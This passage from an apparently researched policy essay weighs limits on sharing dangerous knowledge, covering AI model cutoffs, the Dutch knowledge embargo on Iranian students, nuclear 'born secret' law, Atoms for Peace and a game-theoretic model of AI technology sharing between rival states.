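| Remote use of a model | Get answers and have the model do work, within the supplier's rules | All future use, within hours |
| A copy of the model weights | Run and adapt the model without asking anyone | Nothing |
| Knowledge of how to train such a model | Build its own models, if it has the chips, data and electricity | Nothing |

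Unlike Anthropic's customers, some of its foreign employees presumably knew a good deal about how the company trained its models. The order could not remove that knowledge and only stopped them from using the result.

The distinction is imperfect. If a model describes a flaw in a piece of software, the user can keep that explicit knowledge after losing access. A rival can also collect many of a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This method, called distillation, was part of the reported worry about China. Remote use can therefore pass on some of the ability to build, though far less than the weights or the training methods would.

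Denying a country the use of a model and denying it the knowledge to build one are unfair in different ways. Losing the use of a model does immediate harm, as van Staden found, but the supplier can restore access in a day. A country without the knowledge to build models may notice no harm for years if it can rent someone else's, even as it becomes more dependent on the owner. A treaty that let everyone use advanced models but let only a few states build them would largely answer the complaint about lost development. It would not answer the complaint about unequal voice unless users also had some say over when the owners could cut them off.

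European researchers divided along the same line, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure their use through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted Europe to build capable models of its own. Röttger's approach would be quicker, but a contract would give little protection against an order that took effect within hours. Building models would take more than knowledge. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed out that Europe also lacks the large data centres and the electricity to run them.

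## What would the limits cost researchers, science and safety?

Governments complain when others restrict knowledge, but much of the harm falls on individuals. Students lose places, researchers lose jobs or wait months for permission, and writers may be forbidden to publish what they have worked out for themselves. Secrecy can also make a dangerous technology less safe, because fewer people can notice mistakes. In one well-documented case, the Dutch government tried to keep nuclear know-how from Iran by excluding Iranians. It lost in court three times, then found that checking everyone was slow and expensive.

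### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

On 23 December 2006 the UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on Iran in Resolution 1737 because Iran had not suspended uranium enrichment (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). Paragraph 17 "calls upon" all states to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of missiles for nuclear weapons. For most of the other measures the Council used "decides", which binds UN members. "Calls upon" is usually weaker, and the Council let states choose how to carry out paragraph 17, but it did require them to report what they had done.

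In 2007, two Dutch ministers wrote to universities asking for "great restraint" in admitting Iranians. Before there was any rule, the technical universities of Twente and Eindhoven promptly excluded all Iranian students (Slegers, *How to keep out foreign researchers?*). Twente argued that it could not keep Iranians out of open lectures, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

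The formal ban followed in July 2008 and barred people with Iranian nationality from five nuclear sites and certain parts of master's courses. It did not cover bachelor's degrees, which the government thought too general to matter, and officials promised to consider exceptions, Dawn reported.

Three Dutch-Iranian dual nationals sued: a student, a doctoral researcher and a professor. The professor, Nasser Kalantar, told UKrant in *Knowledge embargo has a price* that he had no way to give up his Iranian nationality, so he could do nothing to exempt himself from the ban. The students' spokesman, Behnam Taebi, told Expatica that they objected to the Dutch interpretation of the resolution, not to the resolution itself.

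The claimants won at every level. In February 2010 the district court in The Hague found that the ban breached the prohibition of discrimination in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the state had no objective and reasonable justification for singling out Iranians (Kernenergie in Nederland). The appeal court agreed in April 2011. According to the claimants' press release, *Gerechtshof*, the court held that the Security Council had never asked states to exclude a whole group, that the ban was ineffective, and that a state wanting to protect its secrets should take measures that apply to everyone. In December 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it could not apply the sanctions without a nationality test, pointing out that other countries had managed to do so.

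The government had a serious legal argument, because under the UN Charter a state's duties to the UN override its duties under other treaties. The Supreme Court nonetheless held that Dutch judges could fully review whether a national measure respected fundamental rights, even when the measure carried out a Security Council resolution (Busstra, 2014, *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*). Busstra, an adviser at the Dutch foreign ministry, thinks the judges followed recent European rulings too readily and should have done their own reasoning. Governments negotiating a knowledge treaty would have to expect such reviews, at least in countries with independent courts.

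The appeal court had good reason to doubt that a ban on Iranians would be effective. Such a ban would not have applied to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who took centrifuge knowledge out of the Netherlands in the 1970s and whose network later supplied Iran.

### Checking everyone instead

In 2013 the Dutch government removed the nationality test. Under the new rule, published in the government gazette as *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2013), people of all nationalities needed an exemption to study certain subjects beyond bachelor's level. The annex listed only six, all at Delft University of Technology, including reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. The education minister had to grant the exemption unless there was an unacceptably high risk that the knowledge would reach Iran's weapons work.

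This was a reasonable answer to the courts, but applying the same rules to everyone still put Iranians at a disadvantage. In March 2019 the foreign minister, Stef Blok, announced on television that the government would screen Iranian students and scientists in sensitive subjects. When human rights lawyers objected, he said that everyone in those subjects would be assessed. Slegers found that Iranian researchers then waited more than nine months to learn whether they could stay. Although nobody had ordered them to discriminate, several scientists at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven said they would no longer hire Iranians because they could not hold a post open that long.

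Research groups also had trouble getting off the list. Antonis Vakis, an engineer at the University of Groningen, had once studied a material on the missile control list. His group has since worked mainly on a device for producing energy at sea. Slegers reports that Vakis began asking for his group's removal in 2020 and that the ministry did not answer his letters.

Universities and colleges requested exemptions for more than 2,000 people in five years, according to Delta's *Fifteen rejections due to risk of leaking sensitive information*. Officials refused two and warned of an increased risk in 13 more, together fewer than 1 per cent. The checks may still be useful, because they may have deterred others from applying and a single well-placed person can matter. Bonger and Belleman report that the stricter screening of 2019 followed suspicions that an Iranian student at Delft was gathering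 knowledge about rockets. But Blok said at the time that he had no reason to believe any sensitive knowledge had leaked.

### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers suspended most of these sanctions, including the European Union's ban on specialised teaching. A "snapback" clause allowed the sanctions to return if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and Resolution 1737 came back into force at the end of September. Iran rejected the move (Iran Watch, 2025), and Russia and China also dispute its validity.

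The Dutch government considers the duty to be back in force. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026) restores the full knowledge embargo and keeps the requirement that people of all nationalities obtain an exemption. The explanatory note describes the resolution as instructing states to take every measure needed, which is stronger than the Council's own wording. The list of subjects has grown from six to 14 entries, although advanced physics appears twice. Some entries are as broad as "advanced materials science", but the government's website names particular courses and research groups, so in practice the embargo is narrower than the list suggests.

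The new rule applies regardless of nationality, but officials look for an applicant's personal, academic or professional network in Iran. According to the note, a name and birthplace together can reveal ethnicity, religion or political preference, and applicants should cover their passport photograph. Someone born in Tehran is still much more likely than someone born in Utrecht to have such a network. This may be justified, since links to Iran make a transfer there likely. The rule is fairer than a ban based on nationality because applicants can answer questions about a contact, but Iranians will still carry most of the burden.

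In June 2026 the Dutch education minister, Rianne Letschert, dropped a much larger scheme after experts advised that it would not be effective, feasible or proportionate, according to DutchNews' *Plan to screen students working with “sensitive tech” scrapped* (2026). The previous cabinet had wanted to vet all master's students and researchers working with sensitive technology, about 8,000 a year, in fields such as generative AI and quantum cryptography. The plan covered Dutch and other EU citizens because checking only people from outside the EU would have been discriminatory. Letschert is looking for a more workable plan and has given universities an extra €80 million over five years for their own precautions.

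A rough calculation shows why proportionality was a problem. At the older scheme's rate, officials would have flagged about 60 of the 8,000 applicants each year. TU Delft, which expected to handle at least 3,500 of the cases, estimated the wait at four weeks, possibly eight. If every applicant started work four weeks late, the delays would total about 615 years of work annually, or roughly ten years for each person flagged. Many applicants would have used the time for something else, so the true loss would have been smaller. But most of the new fields were further from weapons than reactor physics is, so the checks might also have found less.

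The exclusions continued after the plan was dropped. Universities make their own risk assessments, and DutchNews reports that hundreds of placements a year fall through as a result. That is far more than the government ever refused, and a candidate whom a university turns down has no official decision to contest.

### Britain's vetting scheme

Britain has screened foreign postgraduates since November 2007 under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office runs. Students in listed subjects need a certificate to get a visa, and since 2021 researchers have needed one too. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and a few other partners are exempt.

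The British scheme therefore also sorts people by nationality, but it lists trusted countries rather than suspect ones, so an Iranian applicant goes through the same procedure as a Brazilian. This is much cheaper than vetting everybody and avoids singling out one nationality, although it would miss an agent with an American or French passport. The scheme is also close to what the Dutch cabinet rejected as discriminatory.

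Refusals rose quickly once the government widened the scheme to cover advanced military technology and working researchers. The Foreign Office turned down 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures the Guardian published in 2023. Officials may have been catching more dangerous people, or they may have become more cautious. Outsiders cannot tell which, or how many of the 1,104 were dangerous, because the evidence is secret.

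### Secret from birth

Vetting limits who may learn something, but American law on nuclear weapons also limits what people may say about their own ideas. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, or its use to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret until an official releases it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On the government's reading, a physicist with no access to official secrets who works out a weapon principle at home has produced restricted data. The government can ask a court to stop the physicist from disclosing it, and disclosure can be a crime if the physicist has reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another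 country.

The main test of this doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had never held a security clearance, wrote an article for The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, explaining in outline how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and wanted to show that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear policy. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that facts that were already public could become secret again when someone combined them.

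In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. The Progressive*. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning has no obvious limit, because a judge who weighs an ordinary harm against even a tiny chance of annihilation will rule for the government almost every time. The same would be true in cases about engineered pandemics or superintelligence.

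Secrecy also affected the trial. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but its editors refused to, so the lawyers could not discuss parts of the case with their clients. Then a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found relevant reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and The Progressive published the article that autumn.

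The injunction delayed Morland's article by about six months, but it also drew worldwide attention to the article and suggested that much of it was right. Because the government withdrew its case, no appeal court decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. The Dutch dispute over the H5N1 paper also ended without a ruling on the government's power. People who want to publish therefore still do not know what the law allows, and the cautious ones will probably keep quiet.

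A born-secret rule for AI or biology would affect many more people than the nuclear rule does. Most experts on nuclear weapon design work for governments and accepted secrecy when they took the job, whereas companies, universities and students all develop methods for training AI models. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban publication of prohibited AI research. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

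### How secrecy can make a technology less safe

Secrecy can reduce safety, partly by hiding errors, although supporters of limits usually present them as trading some openness for more safety. When scientists withheld the botulinum sequence, for example, fewer laboratories could find out that existing antitoxins worked. The Soviet nuclear industry kept a more serious secret. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad pointed to weaknesses in its design. The ministry in charge did not share the findings with the operators of similar reactors elsewhere, and in 1986 the crew of one of these, at Chernobyl, did not know how dangerous their reactor could become at low power. Knowing of the danger would have given them a chance to avoid it, though they might still have made mistakes.

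Secrecy also affects the officials who make policy. Hatz summarises a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. They argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside a government and undermine the trust that rivals need to cooperate, and that excessive secrecy was one reason support for the Baruch Plan faded. President Harry Truman seems to have been shocked in April 1947 when the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission told him how few bombs the country had, and almost none of the American diplomats who had spent the previous year negotiating over the arsenal knew its size.

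The Baruch Plan had other problems, so openness alone would probably not have saved it. But the finding is still a problem for a knowledge treaty, because its members would have to trust one another enough to accept inspections while hiding the research they most feared the others having.

As Hatz describes it, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of whether rivals can at least share safety measures compared cases in which the United States did or did not help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. Ding found that the outcome depended on trust and on how complex the technology was. A state can pass on a simple safety idea in a speech or a document. For a complex system, engineers from both sides have to work together, because much of the skill is tacit. Each side may then reveal how its own weapons work.

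Limits on sharing knowledge about nuclear weapons can also keep safety technology from spreading. One example is the electronic lock, which prevents anyone from using a weapon without a code. The American government publicly described the idea in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. But in the early 1990s it declined to give China the technology, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons, even though both countries knew that good locks on China's weapons would make everyone safer.

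AI safety may have the same problem. Rival laboratories could easily exchange a list of dangerous behaviours to test for, but it would be harder for them to compare how they train a model to avoid those behaviours, because the same methods may make the model more capable. A treaty that banned sharing these methods would need an exception for safety work, and officials would have to decide which work qualified.

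Limits could also take away tools that safety researchers want. Some AI companies plan to have advanced models do much of the research on making later models safe, and a ban on building more capable models would rule that out. Scher and colleagues reply that the first models able to help might not be trustworthy, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. Their argument is persuasive for models that nobody can check, but less so for narrower help, such as finding flaws in an experiment, where people can verify the answer.

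There is also a good safety argument for slowing research without hiding it. According to Hatz, Toby Ord rejects leaving safety work until just before someone builds powerful AI, because he expects even well-guarded ideas to leak quickly. A halt that applied to everyone would give researchers time for safety work that they could not get from a secret lead.

### The power to license research

A body that decides what people may study can use that power against its critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing in which that opposition was one of the charges. His lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room when secret evidence came up. The decision cut Oppenheimer off from the information that made his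 advice useful, so the commission did not need to censor him. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been flawed.

Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that governments could abuse their treaty by arguing that a handful of people controlling a superintelligence would be a greater danger. They add that the American government already conducts surveillance, controls exports and restricts publication of nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

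The comparison is partly fair, because a government that abuses research licences can lose an election or fall, whereas rulers backed by a superintelligence might stay in power permanently. But the reply fits poorly with the rest of Scher and colleagues' argument. A small group can rule through a superintelligence only if it can control it, and they do not expect developers to learn how in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a treaty there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 20 per cent chance that its makers can control it, and a 50 per cent chance that they then use it to seize power. The overall risk of such a seizure is 5 per cent. If the chance of control is only 2 per cent, as a pessimist might think, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent. A lower chance of control strengthens the case for a treaty to prevent extinction, but weakens the claim that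 the treaty also protects people from tyranny.

A private takeover could harm everyone at some uncertain time, while surveillance would affect AI researchers as soon as the treaty took effect. The treaty would also let governments keep the AI they already have, including any they use to watch their own citizens. Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on publishing nuclear research as one precedent, but those restrictions led to the case against The Progressive.

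The proposed safeguards would work best in countries whose courts can restrain the government, where researchers need them least. The Dutch claimants won because their courts could overrule a minister. A researcher in China could not count on that, because the Communist Party controls the courts. China would also be one of the two countries running the treaty. "Control by several countries" would help only if the other countries were willing to defend a foreign scientist against that scientist's own government.

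### Narrow scope, appeal and expiry

Keeping the limits narrow would do the most to reduce the number of people affected. When the Dutch list had six subjects at one university, few students ever needed an exemption, and officials could explain how each subject related to weapons. But a short list would still affect people in the listed subjects, and short lists tend to grow. Sanctions also tend to affect people outside the subjects they target. In 2012 the Dutch immigration service stopped deciding on residence applications from Iranians in any field, according to a message to Delft students quoted in Jadaliyya's *Sanctions Against Iranian Students in the Netherlands*. Iranian physicists told Physics Today in 2010 that the various sanctions made it hard to attend meetings abroad, attract visitors or buy equipment.

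Quick appeals would correct some wrong refusals. Applicants for a Dutch exemption can now object within six weeks of a decision (Government of the Netherlands, *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?*). The original claimants waited almost four and a half years from the ban to the Supreme Court's ruling, longer than many doctoral projects last. After they had won twice, the government said the judgments applied only to them and kept applying the rule to other Iranian students (Officiële bekendmakingen). Reviewers would need the power to see secret evidence and to suspend a rule for everyone. Even then, appeals would not help candidates whom a professor quietly passes over, or reveal errors that no outsider knows about.

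An expiry date would make officials justify a limit again instead of leaving it in place out of habit. Born-secret data has no such date. Scher and colleagues don't set one for their proposed halt either, though they suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record over several years of solving alignment problems. They add that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Under those conditions, the halt could last indefinitely. But a method may still be dangerous when a fixed limit expires, and governments would then have to renew the limit or let the method spread. Expiry would also do little for people the limit had already affected, such as a student refused a doctoral place at 24 whose subject reopened ten years later.

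## Could shared benefits or equal rules answer the unfairness?

Appeals and expiry dates help individuals whom a limit has wronged, but they don't help a country that has fewer rights under a two-class treaty. Governments could compensate that country for its restraint by sharing the technology's benefits, or they could forbid the same knowledge to everyone, including themselves. Sharing has helped to keep states in the nuclear treaty, but the evidence suggests that it is safe only when suppliers hold back the most sensitive know-how, so part of the complaint remains. An equal ban gives every state the same rights on paper, but someone still has to understand the forbidden knowledge well enough to enforce the ban.

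### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Until then the United States had kept most of its nuclear knowledge to itself. Under the Atoms for Peace policy that followed, it released reactor research, trained foreign scientists and supplied small research reactors abroad. The IAEA opened in 1957. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, describes its purpose as improving security by reducing states' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. The idea of peaceful cooperation went into the agency's statute and later, as Hymans (2011) notes, into Article IV of the NPT.

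The policy offered countries reactors and training in exchange for inspections, which suppliers could make a condition of sale. A country that could get the technology openly would have less reason to develop it in secret. But a physicist who learns to run a research reactor also learns things that a weapons programme needs.

### Why a leader might share and a laggard might stop

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of such a trade for AI. One of two states is ahead in research. In each period, each decides whether to fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. A discovery is useful immediately, and more valuable to a state that has it alone. Any new discovery by the leading state may also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the state that makes it and harms the other from then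 on. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader becomes certain to win and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents, but it loses its monopoly on older discoveries. Whether both prefer the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is.

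In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, a period of research costs 1 unit and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery. One new discovery in ten is the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery earns 0.9 per period for a state that has it alone, or 0.45 for each state if both have it. Each state's research causes an average of 0.25 in accident damage to each state per period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value a benefit next period at 95 per cent of its value now, so an income of 1 per period starting next period is worth 19 today.

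For the laggard, the bargain brings an expected change in each period of

−0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.45 × 19 − 0.1 × 4 × 19) = −0.21.

The first term is damage from the leader's accidents. The bracket contains the gain from an older discovery, which the laggard receives nine times in ten, and the loss if the leader has made the breakthrough instead. The bargain has a 4 per cent chance of ending in any period, so its total value to the laggard is −0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4, compared with zero if all research stopped.

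The same method gives the value of racing at each gap. The leader's figures apply just after it makes an ordinary discovery and has to choose whether to share.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: deal or race | Leader: share or refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | The deal holds |
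| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | The leader refuses |

This matches Stafford and Trager's result that a deal is possible only when the gap is 2, which they call the "Goldilocks effect". A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a share.

Lower stakes can make cooperation harder. In this example, the leader shares because it fears losing. If the loser lost 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse even at a gap of 1, because refusing would be worth 27.9 and sharing would still be worth 26.8.

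The deal can also hold without being fair. At a gap of 2, measured at the start of a period, the leader gains about 12.3 by cooperating instead of racing, while the laggard gains about 2.2. The laggard accepts because a race would leave it worse off, though it would have done better if everyone had stopped. A country's signature is therefore weak evidence that the deal is fair.

### Bargains without perfect inspection

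The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager dropped that assumption for one side at a time. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. If it pulls ahead, it may win, and if it fails, it still receives the leader's discoveries. But it has to pay for the research, it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. Cheating can therefore be unwise when the breakthrough is probably far away, or when accidents are likely or damaging.

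In the other version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader shares one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule, so the laggard can check that it is complying without knowing what else it has found. The arrangement can collapse through bad luck. If the leader goes long enough without a new discovery, it will have nothing left to share, and the laggard will not be able to tell this from cheating.

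Neither version covers the case where both sides are hiding something, which is more likely between rival powers. Stafford and Trager accept that real agreements will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating. They also point out that their model includes only the two rivals' interests, and that humanity might do better with a total ban on the most dangerous research.

Money is sometimes a poor substitute for knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap widens with each discovery. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing earlier, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying earlier still, so the deal can unravel before it starts. Sharing technology prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to race again. (In other cases, where discoveries come slowly,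 payments can work and sharing cannot.)

Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a bargain of this kind. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and the superpowers added the promises on peaceful technology after other governments objected. The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading, because in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping the states that signed and was willing to help some that did not. Both could be partly right, because the exchange seems to have become stricter after the treaty was in force. According to a 2020 study by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, which Stafford and Trager cite, most large suppliers began to insist after India's 1974 nuclear test that customers join nonproliferation agreements, and the prospect of nuclear technology then persuaded some states to join the NPT.

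In the model, the bargain lasts because the laggard could still race. This is a difficulty because critics of Atoms for Peace object that peaceful nuclear help gave states that ability.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested the objection on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

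Individual cases show how civilian nuclear aid could help a weapons programme. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, an article based on his later book, Fuhrmann notes that India's 1974 test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States gave Iran a research reactor while the two were allies, and Iran used fuel irradiated in it for secret experiments between 1988 and 1992. North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union under a civilian programme.

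Showing that the help caused the weapons programmes is harder, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian technology. Fuhrmann's own doctoral research, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and that states which had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. Suppliers were mostly helping allies and enemies of their enemies. Some of the link between help and weapons may therefore exist because states pursuing weapons sought and received more help. The finding is also a problem for defenders of the bargain, since it means that suppliers often failed to reward restraint.

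Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called "sensitive" assistance: helping another state to design or build nuclear weapons, giving it a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or helping it to build plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Twelve states received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig found that it raised the risk of a state acquiring the bomb by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. The rise was 338 per cent among states that already had weapons programmes, and more than 1,200 per cent when he compared recipients only with similar states that had received none.

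These effects are very large, but they rest on few cases. Only nine states acquired the bomb in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig found that leaving out any one of the three did not change his main result. Matching similar states also cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as how badly a government wanted the bomb. France helped Israel partly because it was willing to see Israel get the bomb. Kroenig also left out scientific exchanges, research reactors and power stations, so most of the help he studied was not what Atoms for Peace promised.

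The IAEA's aid is the closest test of the official bargain. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's Technical Cooperation programme, which they describe as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The same doubt about cause applies, because a government planning a weapons programme might ask for this kind of aid. But much of the agency's aid goes to other fields, such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, so it could restrict help with the fuel cycle and still offer poorer members substantial benefits.

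Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, provides the main evidence on the other side. He examined whether states building or running nuclear power stations were more likely to start seeking weapons, counting each country once for every year from 1954 to 2000.

| Situation in that year | Country-years | Chance of starting to seek weapons |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
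| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The second comparison depends on about four cases among the 780, so it is less worrying than it looks. When Miller allowed for differences in wealth, industry and security, none of his nine statistical models showed a clear link, and seven suggested slightly less risk. Twenty-eight states with nuclear energy programmes never pursued weapons. Miller's explanation is political. A power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch, and a state that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. He admits that a real effect would be hard to detect because these events are so rare.

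Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller counted reactors while Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered training or research. More than twenty states in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor, so they received some knowledge without becoming dependent on a supplier. Hymans goes further than Miller, arguing that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

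Together, the studies suggest that sharing peaceful knowledge sometimes spreads the dangerous kind, and that the risk depends heavily on what suppliers share. Help with making fuel or designing weapons is much more dangerous than help with running a power station. The evidence is mixed on training, which is the nearest equivalent to what a treaty on knowledge would share.

In 2004 President George W. Bush called on nuclear suppliers to stop selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology to any state that did not already have it, but the proposal failed to win agreement (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). It would have added a second division between states to the NPT's, again based on who had the technology first. The United States has had more success with individual countries. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) discusses agreements under which Taiwan and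 the United Arab Emirates received nuclear cooperation and gave up making their own fuel. Such countries get nuclear electricity but still depend on suppliers for fuel.

### Sharing AI through chips or a supervised service

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe adapted Eisenhower's idea in "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay for the website Lawfare. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and a few allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so they can offer other countries access to chips or refuse it.

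Chips are a more lasting benefit than a service because the supplier cannot easily take them back and a country can use them for its own purposes. That also makes them riskier to share, since the country could use them to train a forbidden model as well as to run a permitted one. The supplier still keeps some influence, because a buyer that wants to keep up will need new chips within a few years.

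A supervised service, in which customers use a model remotely, is safer for the supplier. Filters check each request, and the supplier keeps the model weights, records requests and can close accounts. But a foreign hospital or ministry may have to let the supplier see what it is working on, and it loses all access to the model if the service stops, as customers found when the American government cut off two models in June 2026.

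Stafford and Trager briefly mention this kind of access and class it with payments rather than with shared knowledge. If they are right, it has the same weakness as payments. A country that rents a model and does no research of its own falls further behind each year, so its supplier has less and less reason to keep the terms generous. Such access therefore answers the complaint about lost development only for as long as the supplier chooses to provide it.

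Governments could make a country's access harder to withdraw and still preserve safety. A supplier has to be able to act within minutes to suspend a user who is planning an attack, but it rarely needs to suspend a whole country that fast. A treaty could let the supplier decide alone when to suspend a user, but require notice and an independent panel's approval before it suspends a country.

Nuclear fuel offers a precedent for a guaranteed supply. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member in good standing whose normal supply has failed and who cannot buy fuel elsewhere. A similar reserve for AI might be a copy of a model on computers in a neutral country. It would be harder to guard, because the host could copy the model's weights without causing the measurable shortfall that stealing uranium would. The supplier could encrypt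 the weights and use tamper-resistant chips, but it would have to trust both protections to withstand a government with physical access to the computers.

### The same ban for everyone

An equal ban doesn't have to compensate members for unequal rights, because every member gives up the same thing. The chemical and biological weapons conventions show the practical benefits of this approach.

| Treaty | Members | Some states outside | Who faces routine inspection | Serious breaches |
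|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | India, Israel, Pakistan | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Iraq, Libya, North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Israel | Nobody | Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | All members with relevant sites | Syria; several governments also accuse Russia, which denies it |

Equal rules have made almost no difference to the number of members, but more to legitimacy. No government now openly claims a right to chemical or biological weapons, whereas most nuclear-armed states openly defend their arsenals. When Syria's government came under pressure after a nerve gas attack near Damascus in 2013, the United States and Russia could tell it to join the chemical convention and disarm without claiming a right to keep such weapons themselves, and Syria agreed. In 2023 the United States destroyed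 the last chemical weapons in any member's declared stockpile.

Members have still cheated on equal bans. Investigators for the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons again after the country joined. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. An equal ban requires the strongest states to give something up, which gives them a reason to cheat, and they are the hardest members to punish. The NPT avoids much of this problem by letting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons.

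The two conventions may also have succeeded partly because the major powers that renounced chemical and biological weapons could still rely on their own nuclear weapons or an ally's. Leading states would give up more by renouncing the most capable AI, because it has no obvious substitute. An equal ban on a biological method with little military value would be easier to agree on.

### Equality once some already know

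A ban that applied equally to all states would still preserve the lead of those that already knew the banned method. Soviet diplomats raised this objection to the Baruch Plan. If the ban collapsed, those states might need only months to start again, while the others might need several years.

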